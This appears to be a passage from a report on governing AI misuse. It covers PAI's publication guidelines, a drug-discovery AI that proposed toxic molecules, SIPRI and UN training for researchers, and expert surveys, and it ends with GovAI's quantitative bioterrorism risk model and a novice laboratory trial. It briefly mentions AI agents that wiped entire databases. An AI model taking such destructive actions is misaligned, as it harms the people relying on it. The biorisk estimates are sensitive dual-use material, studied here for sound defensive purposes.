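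PAI's rule of thumb was that a paper should discuss risks in proportion to its contribution, so a minor improvement needs only a short statement that cites earlier work. PAI conceded in a footnote that a small improvement to a harmful technology could be the one that brings it into wide use. It also recognized that the rule might tempt authors to play down their results, and that a careful list of possible misuses could serve as a "roadmap" for attackers, which is the information hazard that Bostrom described.

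Early in the project, PAI imagined a pool of experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, who would advise on difficult publication decisions, but in 2021 a database of such experts was still only a suggestion. PAI also suggested that AI researchers consider an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but warned that its effectiveness was uncertain. That board had once recommended that scientists remove parts of their research before publication, but it reversed its advice when they submitted a revised manuscript, so it never became clear whether they would have complied.

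It is hard to tell how much effect PAI's recommendations had. Before PAI published its guidelines, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work in 2020 and introduced a checklist for its 2021 meeting. PAI built on these experiments. Two years later, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* still described norms on releasing models as in flux, and suggested that researchers who work on language might need their own organisation like PAI.

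### A test from drug discovery

The experiment in which scientists used AI to design toxic molecules is a good test of the recommendations, because the scientists were not security specialists and had no bad intentions. In 2020 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to talk about how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. The invitation was to a conference Spiez holds every two years on new science that might affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. The scientists later wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

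They tried it with the company's own software. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent and others it predicted to be even more toxic. The scientists made none of them. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program. They decided not to refine the results or test anything. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they stopped at the right point, because once they had shown the threat, they had a duty not to push it further.

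Urbina and Ekins published a short account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 with two co-authors, one of them Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London. They left out details of their method but let the journal's reviewers see them. Ekins explains in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the slides for a later talk, that Spiez reviewed and approved the paper before the authors submitted it. The editor and reviewers then removed further details that the authors had been willing to print. The process took five months, and the journal then accidentally published the paper before telling the authors.

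Much of this resembles what PAI had recommended to journals. People with the right expertise assessed the danger separately, and the journal published the work in a reduced form. Liesbeth Venema, who worked at the journal, had contributed to PAI's guidelines, so the editors may well have known them, though Ekins does not credit PAI in his account. The authors also received the kind of recognition PAI had hoped research leaders would give, though much of it came from governments. Ekins lists a White House briefing, a talk to the Australia Group (states that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons), an invitation to a workshop of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and a phone call from the FBI.

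The recommendations to researchers and their managers would have helped less in this case. Both rely on scientists to notice the danger in their own work, and these scientists had studied neurotoxins and Ebola without noticing it. No one reviewed the experiment before it ran. Ekins now advises others to weigh risks and benefits before they start, and asks of his own study, "should it have even happened?" PAI's rule of thumb would not have helped much either. Urbina says the work was no different from what the company did every day, so its technical contribution was small. PAI also said that closeness to a high-stakes use calls for a longer discussion, but someone has to recognise that use first. Here it was Spiez Laboratory, which was outside the AI community, that recognised it.

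Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use* draws a similar lesson from the case, arguing that good intentions and better training will not be enough without attention to the social setting in which scientists work. The researchers in the case asked for somewhat more than training. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), they proposed a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for purposes other than medicine. They also wanted developers to offer models through a controlled online interface and to provide code only on request.

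Some experts doubted that the study showed a serious threat. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thought new controls would be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help produce a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied in effect that getting candidates quickly could still speed up the work. King's College London added that many companies make chemicals to order and few checks would stop them making a new toxic agent.

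Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that the experiment only predicted which molecules were toxic, without measuring their toxicity, and that an attacker would still have to make the substance and find a way to use it. But her objection matters more for regulation than for publication. The researchers could give their warning without the details, so they lost little by withholding them, even if the danger was small. The decision is harder when, as often happens, other scientists need the withheld details to check or use the result.

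### Rules for synthetic media

PAI's 2023 Synthetic Media Framework sets out voluntary practices for organisations that build tools for generating images, audio and video with AI, create content with those tools or distribute that content. It addresses issues such as consent and whether viewers can tell that something is artificial. Unlike the publication guidelines, which are about what a researcher should release, the framework also covers what happens once a tool is in use.

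Organisations that support the framework write case studies of how they applied it. PAI has analysed studies from 18 of them, and its annual report lists Google, Meedan and Code for Africa as the final round. Meedan and Code for Africa are civil society groups, so PAI did not hear only from companies that sell or host synthetic media. No comparable collection exists to show whether laboratories followed PAI's publication guidelines. However, the organisations describe their own conduct and are likely to choose cases they can defend.

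The framework would probably have done little to stop whoever made the fake recording before Slovakia's 2023 election. A forger who wants to deceive voters will not label the result, and anyone with an open-weight model can avoid a toolmaker's rules. The framework is more relevant to the companies that offer voice cloning and the platforms where such a clip spreads, since they can require consent or add a label. They also have reputations to protect, which gives them some reason to follow a voluntary code.

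PAI now seems dissatisfied with principles alone. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026, it announced two tools for assessing whether AI systems are ethical, safe and trustworthy. PAI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said in the press release that the field had principles but lacked proof.

### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights group, had reached a harsher version of that conclusion six years earlier. When it joined PAI in 2019, it wrote that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. It was therefore always likely to be an uneasy partner in an organisation that issues voluntary advice, and it resigned in October 2020.

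In its resignation letter, Access Now said that it had learned from its peers but had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" within PAI. It had hoped to influence companies, but did not find that PAI had changed their attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also said that PAI's publications were of little use to it because members disagreed so widely. Access Now wanted red lines, including a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and concluded that PAI would never agree to this.

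PAI's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied in an interview with VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time, that PAI had been running programmes for only two years, and that companies had begun to make incremental changes. As evidence, she said that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection competition that PAI oversaw. She also pointed to PAI's work on fairness and transparency, but would not name the organisations involved. On facial recognition, she said that PAI decides case by case where it can have the most effect and is not always in the best position to take a stance.

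Lyons had a fair point about time, but her evidence was weak. A contest to detect fakes costs a company little and may help its business, whereas a ban on facial recognition would have forced Amazon and Microsoft, which VentureBeat listed among the best-known vendors, to give up a product. PAI had taken sides when it opposed the use of algorithms to decide which defendants to hold before trial, but it seems to have found this harder when large members had a direct stake.

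The dispute also shows a limit to what PAI can do about misuse. Access Now objected to uses of facial recognition that the sellers approve of, which fall outside the usual definition of misuse. PAI is better suited to addressing harms that its corporate members also want to prevent, such as fraud with cloned voices.

Lyons and Horvitz announced Lyons's departure from PAI in December 2020, in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*. Lyons left the next month, and Finlay took over. VentureBeat named EFF, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020, but they are not on PAI's 2025 list of partners. PAI gives no reasons in the list, and other rights groups, including Article 19 and the American Civil Liberties Union, have stayed.

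### Security in PAI's plans for 2026

Misuse is a modest part of the Partnership on AI's current work. Its *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* begins with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The other priorities are better documentation, international coordination, the protection of authentic human voices online, public understanding and preparation for work with AI, and clearer thinking about national "sovereignty" over AI. None of the six mentions misuse by criminals, armed groups or hostile states.

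PAI treats security mainly as an engineering matter. It wants agents to communicate through secure protocols, and it asks for ways to monitor them and to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. Such monitoring could help catch criminals who use agents, but PAI presents it chiefly as a response to failures. Its cautionary examples from 2025 involve accidents and careless design: AI therapists without guardrails, private conversations that became public, and agents that wiped entire databases. In the same year, Anthropic reported that criminals had used Claude Code for extortion.

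PAI gives more space to geopolitics, though it mostly treats it as a question of supply. It advises governments to map their dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and models, and to weigh the geopolitical advantages and drawbacks of each partnership. It also wants states to recognise one another's tests and certificates so that their rules do not clash. This advice is useful to an economy ministry but offers little to a defence ministry worried about what a rival might do with a civilian model.

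The membership of the committee behind the priorities may partly explain this. Its 20 members include people from Google, Microsoft, Apple and IBM, as well as civil society groups, research institutes and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Some of the companies employ security specialists, and PAI could call on partners such as the Carnegie Endowment. But the invitation that made a drug company think about nerve agents came from people who work on weapons threats, and PAI lists no committee member under a defence, intelligence or arms control body.

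## The SIPRI and United Nations programme to train AI researchers

Between 2022 and 2025, SIPRI and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) ran a programme to teach AI researchers about the misuse of AI, since most never get an invitation like the one Spiez Laboratory sent to the drug company. The programme included student workshops, discussions with companies and professors, and a handbook.

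The programme's premise was that people who work on civilian AI seldom know how their work might affect international security. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs says its earlier work with SIPRI established this. The proposed remedy was responsible innovation, in which researchers identify, weigh and reduce the possible harms of their work before releasing it. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards, 2020) had already applied this idea to AI.

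Boulanin and colleagues found, from evidence they call anecdotal, that graduate students and small companies had an uneven and superficial understanding of the risks. Large companies are better informed. By late 2025, twelve of them, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia, had published safety frameworks that treated misuse as a priority. Small companies told the programme that dual use was rarely a top concern and that they had no staff to assess it. They asked for checklists and simple ways to screen customers.

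### Workshops, a handbook and an article

The programme held 24 events: seven discussions among experts from different sectors, two public panels, six private roundtables with companies, five workshops for graduate students, and four roundtables with professors. More than 200 experts contributed. The European Union paid for the programme. The six advisory board members came from AI, robotics and responsible AI, and the security expertise came mainly from the two organisers.

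UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) describes the programme's two-day student workshops. The first, in Malmö in November 2023, had 24 participants from 17 countries. Workshops in Tallinn and Lisbon followed in 2024 with 18 participants each, including students from China, Iran, India and Syria. The programme later held workshops in Brussels and New York. For Brussels, it offered to pay for students' travel and accommodation and required no prior knowledge of ethics or security. In New York, participants spent the second day talking to senior UN officials, including the Secretary-General's technology envoy.

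The first three workshops reached 60 people. At that rate, all five would have reached about 100, a tiny share of the world's AI students. The organisers therefore also wrote teaching materials that professors could use on their own. UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security*, published on 31 July 2025, explains how decisions about developing and sharing research affect the risk of misuse. It is meant for teachers and individual readers, and includes activities for technical classes.

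In July 2024 Boulanin and several co-authors made the argument to engineers in *AI Missteps Could Unravel Global Peace and Security*, an article for IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a large professional association for engineers. They urged AI researchers to discuss the risks of their work with people outside their field, and named AI Now, GovAI and PAI among the groups that could help. This was sensible advice, but the three groups are quite different. A researcher who wants guidance on publishing a paper would get more from PAI's recommendations than from AI Now's criticism of large companies.

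UNODA describes the handbook's subject as the diversion and misuse of civilian AI by "irresponsible actors". The war in Ukraine has made it harder to say who these are. Ukrainian soldiers have adapted civilian drones with open-source software and cheap parts. Righetti and Boulanin accept in *Navigating the Dual-Use Dilemma* that this helped people defend their country, but point out that a militia or a school shooter could use the same designs. European governments have also grown less worried about military uses of civilian technology, and the European Commission has proposed allowing dual-use projects in its next research programme, which starts in 2028. European researchers may therefore read in an EU-funded handbook that they should guard against military diversion, while EU research funding is open to projects with military uses. They can follow the handbook's advice under this policy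 if they ask who will use their work and for what, but a simple rule against military use would no longer match European policy.

### What the students learn

The programme's model slides, UNODA's *Promoting responsible innovation in AI for peace and security* (2025), divide the teaching into three sessions. The first covers how AI can threaten peace and security, and the second covers the laws, standards and voluntary codes that govern it. In the third, students assess a risk themselves.

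Students start by mapping what could go wrong. One method is a fault tree, which begins with a harmful outcome and traces back through the events that could lead to it. Next, they decide whether the risk is tolerable. They can accept it, reduce it, avoid it by stopping the project, or transfer it to someone better placed to deal with it. According to the slides, acceptance is unlikely when peace and security are at stake. Finally, students choose what to do and work out when they can't handle a problem themselves.

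Boulanin and colleagues give the example of a new algorithm for controlling a swarm of drones. If its inventor posts the code on a public site, armies and criminals can download it too. The inventor might respond with a technical fix, such as limiting what the software can do, or a "diffusion fix", such as sharing the code only with known laboratories. The inventor could instead raise the problem with colleagues, the university or the government.

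In Tallinn and Lisbon, students also practised with scenarios in which a red team looked for ways to misuse a technology and a blue team tried to prevent it. This is a good way to teach people who have never had to think like an attacker, but it is less useful for judging how likely an attack is. The slides define risk as likelihood multiplied by impact, and a robotics student has little basis for estimating how likely an armed group is to want a particular algorithm. With the Federation of American Scientists' formula, the student at least knows to ask about the attacker's intentions and capabilities, but answering those questions usually takes a security specialist.

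### The expert poll and familiarity bias

SIPRI and UNODA also invited recognised experts from government, academia, civil society and industry to rate their concern about AI misuse in the political, cyber and physical domains from 0 to 5. They then asked whether generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) had fundamentally changed each domain by introducing new threats. The other possible answers, taken from the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues, were that it mainly expanded existing threats or changed their typical character.

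| Domain | Mean concern, 0 to 5 | Answers on concern | Experts who called generative AI game-changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 4.9 | 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Cyber | 4.4 | 15 | 9 of 14 |
| Physical | 3.7 | 14 | 3 of 11 |

Fourteen of the 15 experts gave political misuse the highest possible score. When the organisers asked what the international community's primary concern should be, political misuse received 10 votes, cyberattacks 6 and physical attacks 5. With so few experts, replacing one or two could have noticeably changed the averages for cyber and physical misuse. The political question was also very broad. It covered surveillance as well as deception and persuasion, so an expert worried about governments watching their citizens would have given the same answer as one worried about faked recordings.

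Boulanin and colleagues learned more from the discussion that followed. Participants judged threats partly by what they already knew, a familiarity bias that also divides AI researchers and biosecurity experts. The same bias appears in debates about accidents and structural risks. AI experts in richer countries most often raise the loss of human control over AI or mass unemployment, while those who come from poorer countries or study them often put more weight on the inequality and environmental damage that AI is already causing.

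The word "bias" may be slightly unfair to both groups, because they are often answering different questions. AI researchers ask what a model can newly do, while biosecurity experts ask what else an attacker would need. Both can be right, but it is a mistake to treat either answer as a full estimate of the risk. The poll cannot show how common this mistake is, because Boulanin and colleagues did not publish the answers by profession.

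They argue that these disagreements need not delay action, since experts agree that misuse is likely and mostly dispute how severe it will be. That is a good reason to teach researchers general habits of caution, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to spend its next million on election security or on screening orders for dangerous chemicals, because that choice depends on how severe each kind of misuse would be.

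### A survey of American security professionals

In 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed a larger group, most of whom had worked in the US government. In *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili complained that national security leaders and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language". IST wanted to find out what security professionals believed about AI, whereas the programme in Stockholm and New York had mainly tried to teach AI researchers about security.

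*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers that IST collected from 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these people, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, and the median respondent had ten years' experience there. Nearly half had worked at the Defense Department and about a third at the State Department. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions, some with fixed choices and others open-ended. IST kept the answers confidential and mainly described the results rather than testing statistical explanations for them.

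IST chose people with relevant experience, and 93% of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way, so they are not typical of American officials, many of whom have probably thought much less about AI. The foreword says the sample size was meant to keep the group from leaning too far in either direction, but size alone cannot prevent this if people with strong views are more likely to reply. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

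Asked to rank the main threats from advanced AI, 72% of respondents put "adversarial misuse" in their top three, followed by automated disinformation at 51%. "Adversarial misuse" is broader than the usual definition of misuse, so the first figure may support the SIPRI programme's emphasis on misuse less than it seems to. The term could include a Chinese army using a Chinese model as its makers intended, which is not misuse in the usual sense. Respondents were also worried that adversaries' AI could erode American technological superiority.

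The more detailed results provide a rough test of familiarity bias, and those on cyberattacks fit the idea well. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of *AI and the Future of National Security*, most of those who wrote about cyber threats expected AI to make attacks faster, more numerous and easier to launch, rather than to create wholly new kinds. In the SIPRI and UNODA poll, by contrast, 9 of 14 experts from mixed backgrounds thought generative AI had introduced new cyber threats. Still, in the section on cybersecurity, 57% of the American respondents expected AI to favour attackers in the near term, though 88% also expected it to bring significant gains for defence.

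Security professionals were more alarmed about biological weapons than the familiarity argument implies. A third of those who answered thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing such weapons, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years. Another 12% thought it was unlikely ever to do so. Some objected that producing and spreading a pathogen would remain the main obstacle, as biosecurity experts had told SIPRI and UNODA. Others found AI-designed pathogens alarming in themselves.

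Models had improved since the earlier discussions, and most of IST's respondents already followed AI closely, which may explain the difference. People with general security experience may also be less sceptical than specialists who have studied failed weapons programmes. The results still suggest that knowing about security doesn't by itself make people play down AI or the risk of losing control of it, a concern that Boulanin and colleagues associate mainly with AI experts. The median respondent in the IST survey put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, although the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

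IST's respondents also saw slow responses, legal frameworks and poor coordination as bigger gaps in defence than technology. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they worried about the government's dependence on the AI industry's expertise, which could allow companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Officials need their own technical staff to check what companies tell them, so better-informed AI students will not solve this problem unless they go to work for governments.

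Evidence about AI researchers' own attitudes to security work is older. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang and colleagues found that machine learning researchers overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military work, such as logistics. Since then, Boulanin and colleagues note, OpenAI, Google and Meta have become willing to take military contracts. This reflects the views of the companies' leaders, which their engineers may not share. Opposition to weapons work also does not imply indifference to misuse, since a researcher who refuses to work for an army may be especially keen to stop armed groups from exploiting civilian research.

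### Why universities do little

Much university research is theoretical, so doctoral students find it hard to imagine how anyone could use it to cause harm. Applied projects such as the drone swarm pose a clearer risk, but the people doing them seldom have to consider it. A young scholar who delays a paper and approaches a review board earns no credit towards promotion, and if doing so prevents an attack, nobody will notice.

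Most technical degrees also teach little about misuse. Boulanin and colleagues name New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn as universities that have made some effort to include ethics and responsible innovation. Three of them helped to run the programme's workshops, so the organisers were working partly with universities that least needed persuading.

Leonard Günzel, an underwater robotics engineer, describes the problem from a student's side in *Yellow vs Grey Robots*, an essay on the programme's blog. Research robots are yellow and military ones are grey. When a colleague joked that a partner on their project could paint the robot grey and sell it to the military, Günzel realised that nobody had taught him to think about military uses of his work. He had reached master's level without a compulsory ethics course. His classmates would say that someone else would build a technology if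 they did not, or that its use was not up to them.

Günzel attributes this to practical and cultural obstacles rather than laziness. Employers keep asking for new skills, and professors already struggle to fit the foundations of engineering into a degree. Many students choose engineering partly to avoid the humanities, and some departments regard research on ethics as second-rate. In some countries the government sets the curriculum, so professors may not be free to add a course.

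Righetti and Boulanin compare robotics with biology, where two major websites for unpublished papers screen submissions for biosecurity and health risks. Robotics has no such specific regulation and little guidance. They argue that open robotics research is probably more likely to lead to harm than nuclear or biological research, because a home-made robotic weapon needs far fewer resources. They may well be right, but a single biological attack could kill many more people, so stricter rules for biology can be reasonable even if attacks are rarer.

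Universities have some relevant expertise outside their AI departments. Sending software or technical data abroad can require an export licence, and some institutions employ people who check for this. Kolja Brockmann, who co-wrote SIPRI's 2020 report, argues in another essay on the blog that these compliance programmes already teach staff to ask who will receive a technology and how the recipient might divert it. AI training rarely covers these programmes. Using compliance staff would be cheaper than setting up a new board, but they are probably better at checking a customer or a foreign partner than at judging code that anyone can download.

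### What researchers can do before publishing

Boulanin and colleagues argue that researchers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They suggest that researchers use peer review to learn how others might misuse the work, and consult their university's ethics board or staff. Researchers can leave out dangerous details, as the scientists in the toxic molecule experiment did, or release a version of the software with fewer capabilities. Boulanin and colleagues also advise researchers to check that their collaborators will not pass on sensitive material.

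Much of this overlaps with PAI's recommendations, but the advice about collaborators reflects SIPRI's background in arms control. Export control officials routinely check whether buyers are who they claim to be. AI researchers, who often work with people they have met only online, have less practice at this. But such checks might lead a nervous university to avoid students or partners from certain countries without any evidence against them. The programme's organisers presumably would not want that, since they brought Chinese and Iranian students to Tallinn.

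Peer review is probably the weakest of these safeguards. By the time reviewers see a paper, the authors may have already put it online with the code. The reviewers are also likely to be AI researchers, who may miss the same dangers as the authors. An ethics board can help earlier, but only if someone on it knows about weapons or crime. The most useful step for the inventor of a drone swarm algorithm may be to talk to a security specialist before anyone writes the final code.

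Righetti and Boulanin propose shifting some of the burden from individuals to institutions. Funders could require a risk assessment before they pay for a project, and code-sharing sites could ask users to identify themselves and explain why they need high-risk material. Boulanin and colleagues also want universities to count responsible innovation when they promote staff. These ideas are more promising than an appeal to conscience because they change what a young researcher gains or loses by being careful. They could also turn into paperwork if funders reward any completed form, since researchers will soon learn which answers pass.

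### Whether training changes behaviour

There is little evidence that training of this kind changes what researchers do. In its accounts of the workshops, UNODA reports how many students came, where they were from and what they discussed, but not how many later consulted a review board, changed a project or held back code. Students who finished received a UN certificate, which shows that they took part. They had applied to attend, and the organisers selected them partly for their motivation, so many were probably already interested in the subject.

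Günzel cites a study by the sociologist Erin Cech, who found that students' concern for public welfare declined during their engineering education. The study covered US universities and measured attitudes rather than conduct, so it cannot show how AI researchers elsewhere will behave. But if years of study can weaken students' concern, a two-day workshop may not be enough to restore it. Regular discussion in technical classes, which the handbook is meant to support, seems more likely to have a lasting effect.

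The toxic molecule experiment shows that brief contact with security specialists can make a difference. However, Spiez Laboratory approached people whose software was already close to a dangerous use, while most students at a general workshop will never work on anything so sensitive. Training might be more effective if it focused on fields such as drug design, drone control and software security.

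SIPRI and UNODA could test the effect of their workshops at modest cost. They have lists of the students who attended and, presumably, of the applicants they turned down. They could compare the two groups' later papers and public code to see who discussed misuse, sought advice or restricted a release. The comparison would be imperfect because the organisers did not choose students at random, and because an author who discusses risks at greater length has not necessarily reduced them. In a future round, they could make the comparison much fairer by drawing lots among equally suitable applicants.

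## The Centre for the Governance of AI and estimates of misuse risk

Students in the SIPRI and UN workshops had very little information for judging how likely an attack was. Researchers at GovAI try to quantify such judgements. They start from what an AI model can do in a test and estimate how many people might die, or how much money the world might lose, if attackers could use that model.

### From Oxford to London and Washington

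GovAI began about ten years ago as a research group at the University of Oxford. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, recalls in GovAI's annual report for 2025 that the best AI systems then could beat people at Go and some Atari games but had little practical use. The founders were speculating that AI would transform the world. GovAI has since left the university and is now an American non-profit with a British subsidiary. It moved its British office from Oxford to London in April 2025 and started a fellowship in Washington that October. By the end of the year it had 40 full-time staff.

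Much of GovAI's research has little to do with misuse, such as its work on how AI affects jobs and on whether data centres are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates. Most of its work on misuse comes from a threat modelling team that Luca Righetti started in 2025 and John Halstead now leads. (This Righetti is not the one who wrote about robotics with Boulanin.) GovAI's *Threat Modeling* web page lists four studies from December 2025 to July 2026, on bioterrorism, cybercrime, computer worms and the US power grid.

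GovAI uses "threat model" to mean a step-by-step account of who might cause a harm, how they might do it, how likely it is and how bad it would be. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) notes that cybersecurity specialists use the term more narrowly, for the attackers, attack routes and defences that matter to one target. An AI company and a security firm could therefore both set out to write a threat model and produce quite different documents.

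### The arithmetic of a lone attack

Several AI companies have promised extra precautions for models that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But their tests measure things like how well a model answers questions about laboratory work, not how much harm it could cause. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to estimate that harm from the test results.

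Righetti considers only one kind of attack, in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, release a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Nobody has ever done this. Biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, five of them in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks. Righetti chose this case because an epidemic could kill far more people than most other attacks, and lone attackers are among the least capable today and so have a lot to gain from AI.

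The model multiplies six numbers: how many people have the education and money to try, what share could make a known virus in a laboratory, what share would get past the obstacles outside it, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would then die. It resembles the Federation of American Scientists' risk formula but is more detailed.

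Righetti then imagines an AI system that passes two thresholds. In a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. The arrows in the table show which figures change if the system passes both thresholds and nobody adds safeguards. The last row multiplies the figures above it by a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic.

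| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million able people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Resulting chance of an epidemic per year | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

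The last row adds up to about 0.16% today and 1.1% with AI. Righetti's simulations, which draw each number from a range, give 0.15% and about 1.0%. (Righetti labels the third row as the share of people who would get caught or stopped, but the totals are correct only if it is the share who would get through.) Today about three-quarters of the risk comes from biologists, who are few but more likely both to try and to succeed. With AI, about 60% comes from science graduates, because there are so many.

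The trial would measure only one of these changes, the graduates' rise from 1% to 11%. If nothing else changed, the annual chance would be about 0.5%. Righetti gets the rest of the increase by assuming that such a capable model would also help biologists and less educated people, and that word of it would double the share of non-biologists who try. These are reasonable guesses, but no test of a model could confirm the last one. The second threshold changes nothing in the table because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning is roughly offset by the lower average ability of the new attackers.

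Righetti puts expected deaths at 2,000 a year today and 14,000 with AI, a difference of 12,000. Dividing that by the rise in the annual chance of an epidemic gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, less than a tenth of the toll of Covid-19. Yet Righetti's figure for an epidemic is 2.5 million, which would mean more than 20,000 extra deaths a year. The published totals are probably medians, the middle results of many simulations. A few simulated epidemics are enormous and pull the average well above the median. Since "expected deaths" normally means the average, the headline figure probably understates what the model implies.

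Righetti uses a US government value of about $8.75 million per life to put the cost of 12,000 deaths at roughly $100 billion, and concludes that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The number of deaths does meet it, but $100 billion falls short of "hundreds of billions". The comparison is also slightly awkward because nobody would die in about 99 years out of 100, and in the other year more than a million people might.

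Some of the six numbers rest on much better evidence than others. Governments count graduates, and historians have good records of natural pandemics, but there is little evidence of how many people want to cause an epidemic or how long they would keep trying. To estimate persistence, Righetti used cases of terrorist plots and checked the result against studies of diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. These suggested that about half the remaining people give up each time the required effort doubles. If so, an AI system would have to help people who would otherwise quit within a few months.

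Righetti's estimate of a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic relies heavily on private conversations with experts. Righetti left out much of the reasoning because it might help an attacker, and offered to share more with some decision-makers. This is a sensible way to handle an information hazard, but it means most readers have to take an important number on trust.

### What the reviewers found

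Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Righetti deliberately chose specialists with different published views. The reviewers' median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic was 0.1% today and 0.6% with AI. Their median estimate of expected deaths was 2,000 today and 8,000 with AI.

Righetti describes these results as similar to the report's own, which is fair given how wide all the ranges are. However, the six specialists estimated a much smaller effect on deaths. Their median rose from 5,000 a year, which was higher than Righetti's starting figure, to 7,000, which was half Righetti's final one. With only six people, one or two different answers could have changed this result. Some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

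The reviewers had also read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which probably drew their estimates towards it. Righetti accepts this drawback in order to give them detailed information. For a view less influenced by that reasoning, the report also uses *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters.

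### A trial with novices

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a trial much like the one in Righetti's first threshold and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Righetti was one of the two senior authors. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants received safety training but no other instruction in laboratory work. Their tasks together imitated the process of making a virus.

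Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI gave no significant advantage. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the others) and tended to get further through tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

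The trial was less informative than its designers had hoped because so few people succeeded. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result gives no sign that mid-2025 models met Righetti's threshold, but it is too imprecise to rule out a smaller gain.

This is direct evidence on the question that divided AI researchers and biosecurity experts, and it favours the biosecurity experts, who had stressed practical skill. It also shows that a written test can be a poor predictor of what happens in a laboratory. According to GovAI's annual report, the survey by Williams and colleagues found that models had already reached levels of ability that experts did not expect until after 2030. Yet specialists and superforecasters overestimated how much models would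 help beginners, predicting that 27% of people with AI would succeed in the laboratory trial.

The reassurance may not last, since the models tested are now more than a year old. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, who expects people to give biological questions to AI agents that then run specialised tools for them. The trial did not test this. However, it made the task easier in one respect by supplying the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

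### A standard for reporting tests

Estimating risk from a company's test requires knowing how the company ran the test. Companies publish their results in model reports, documents that accompany a new model, but often leave out basic details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for written tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The eight authors, two of whom worked at GovAI, consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

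STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. To meet them, a company has to report, for example, what threat a test is relevant to, how it marked the answers, how human experts did on the same questions, and what result would have changed the company's mind. The standard covers only how clearly a company reports a test. A company could meet every criterion with a poor test, but outsiders could then see that it was poor.

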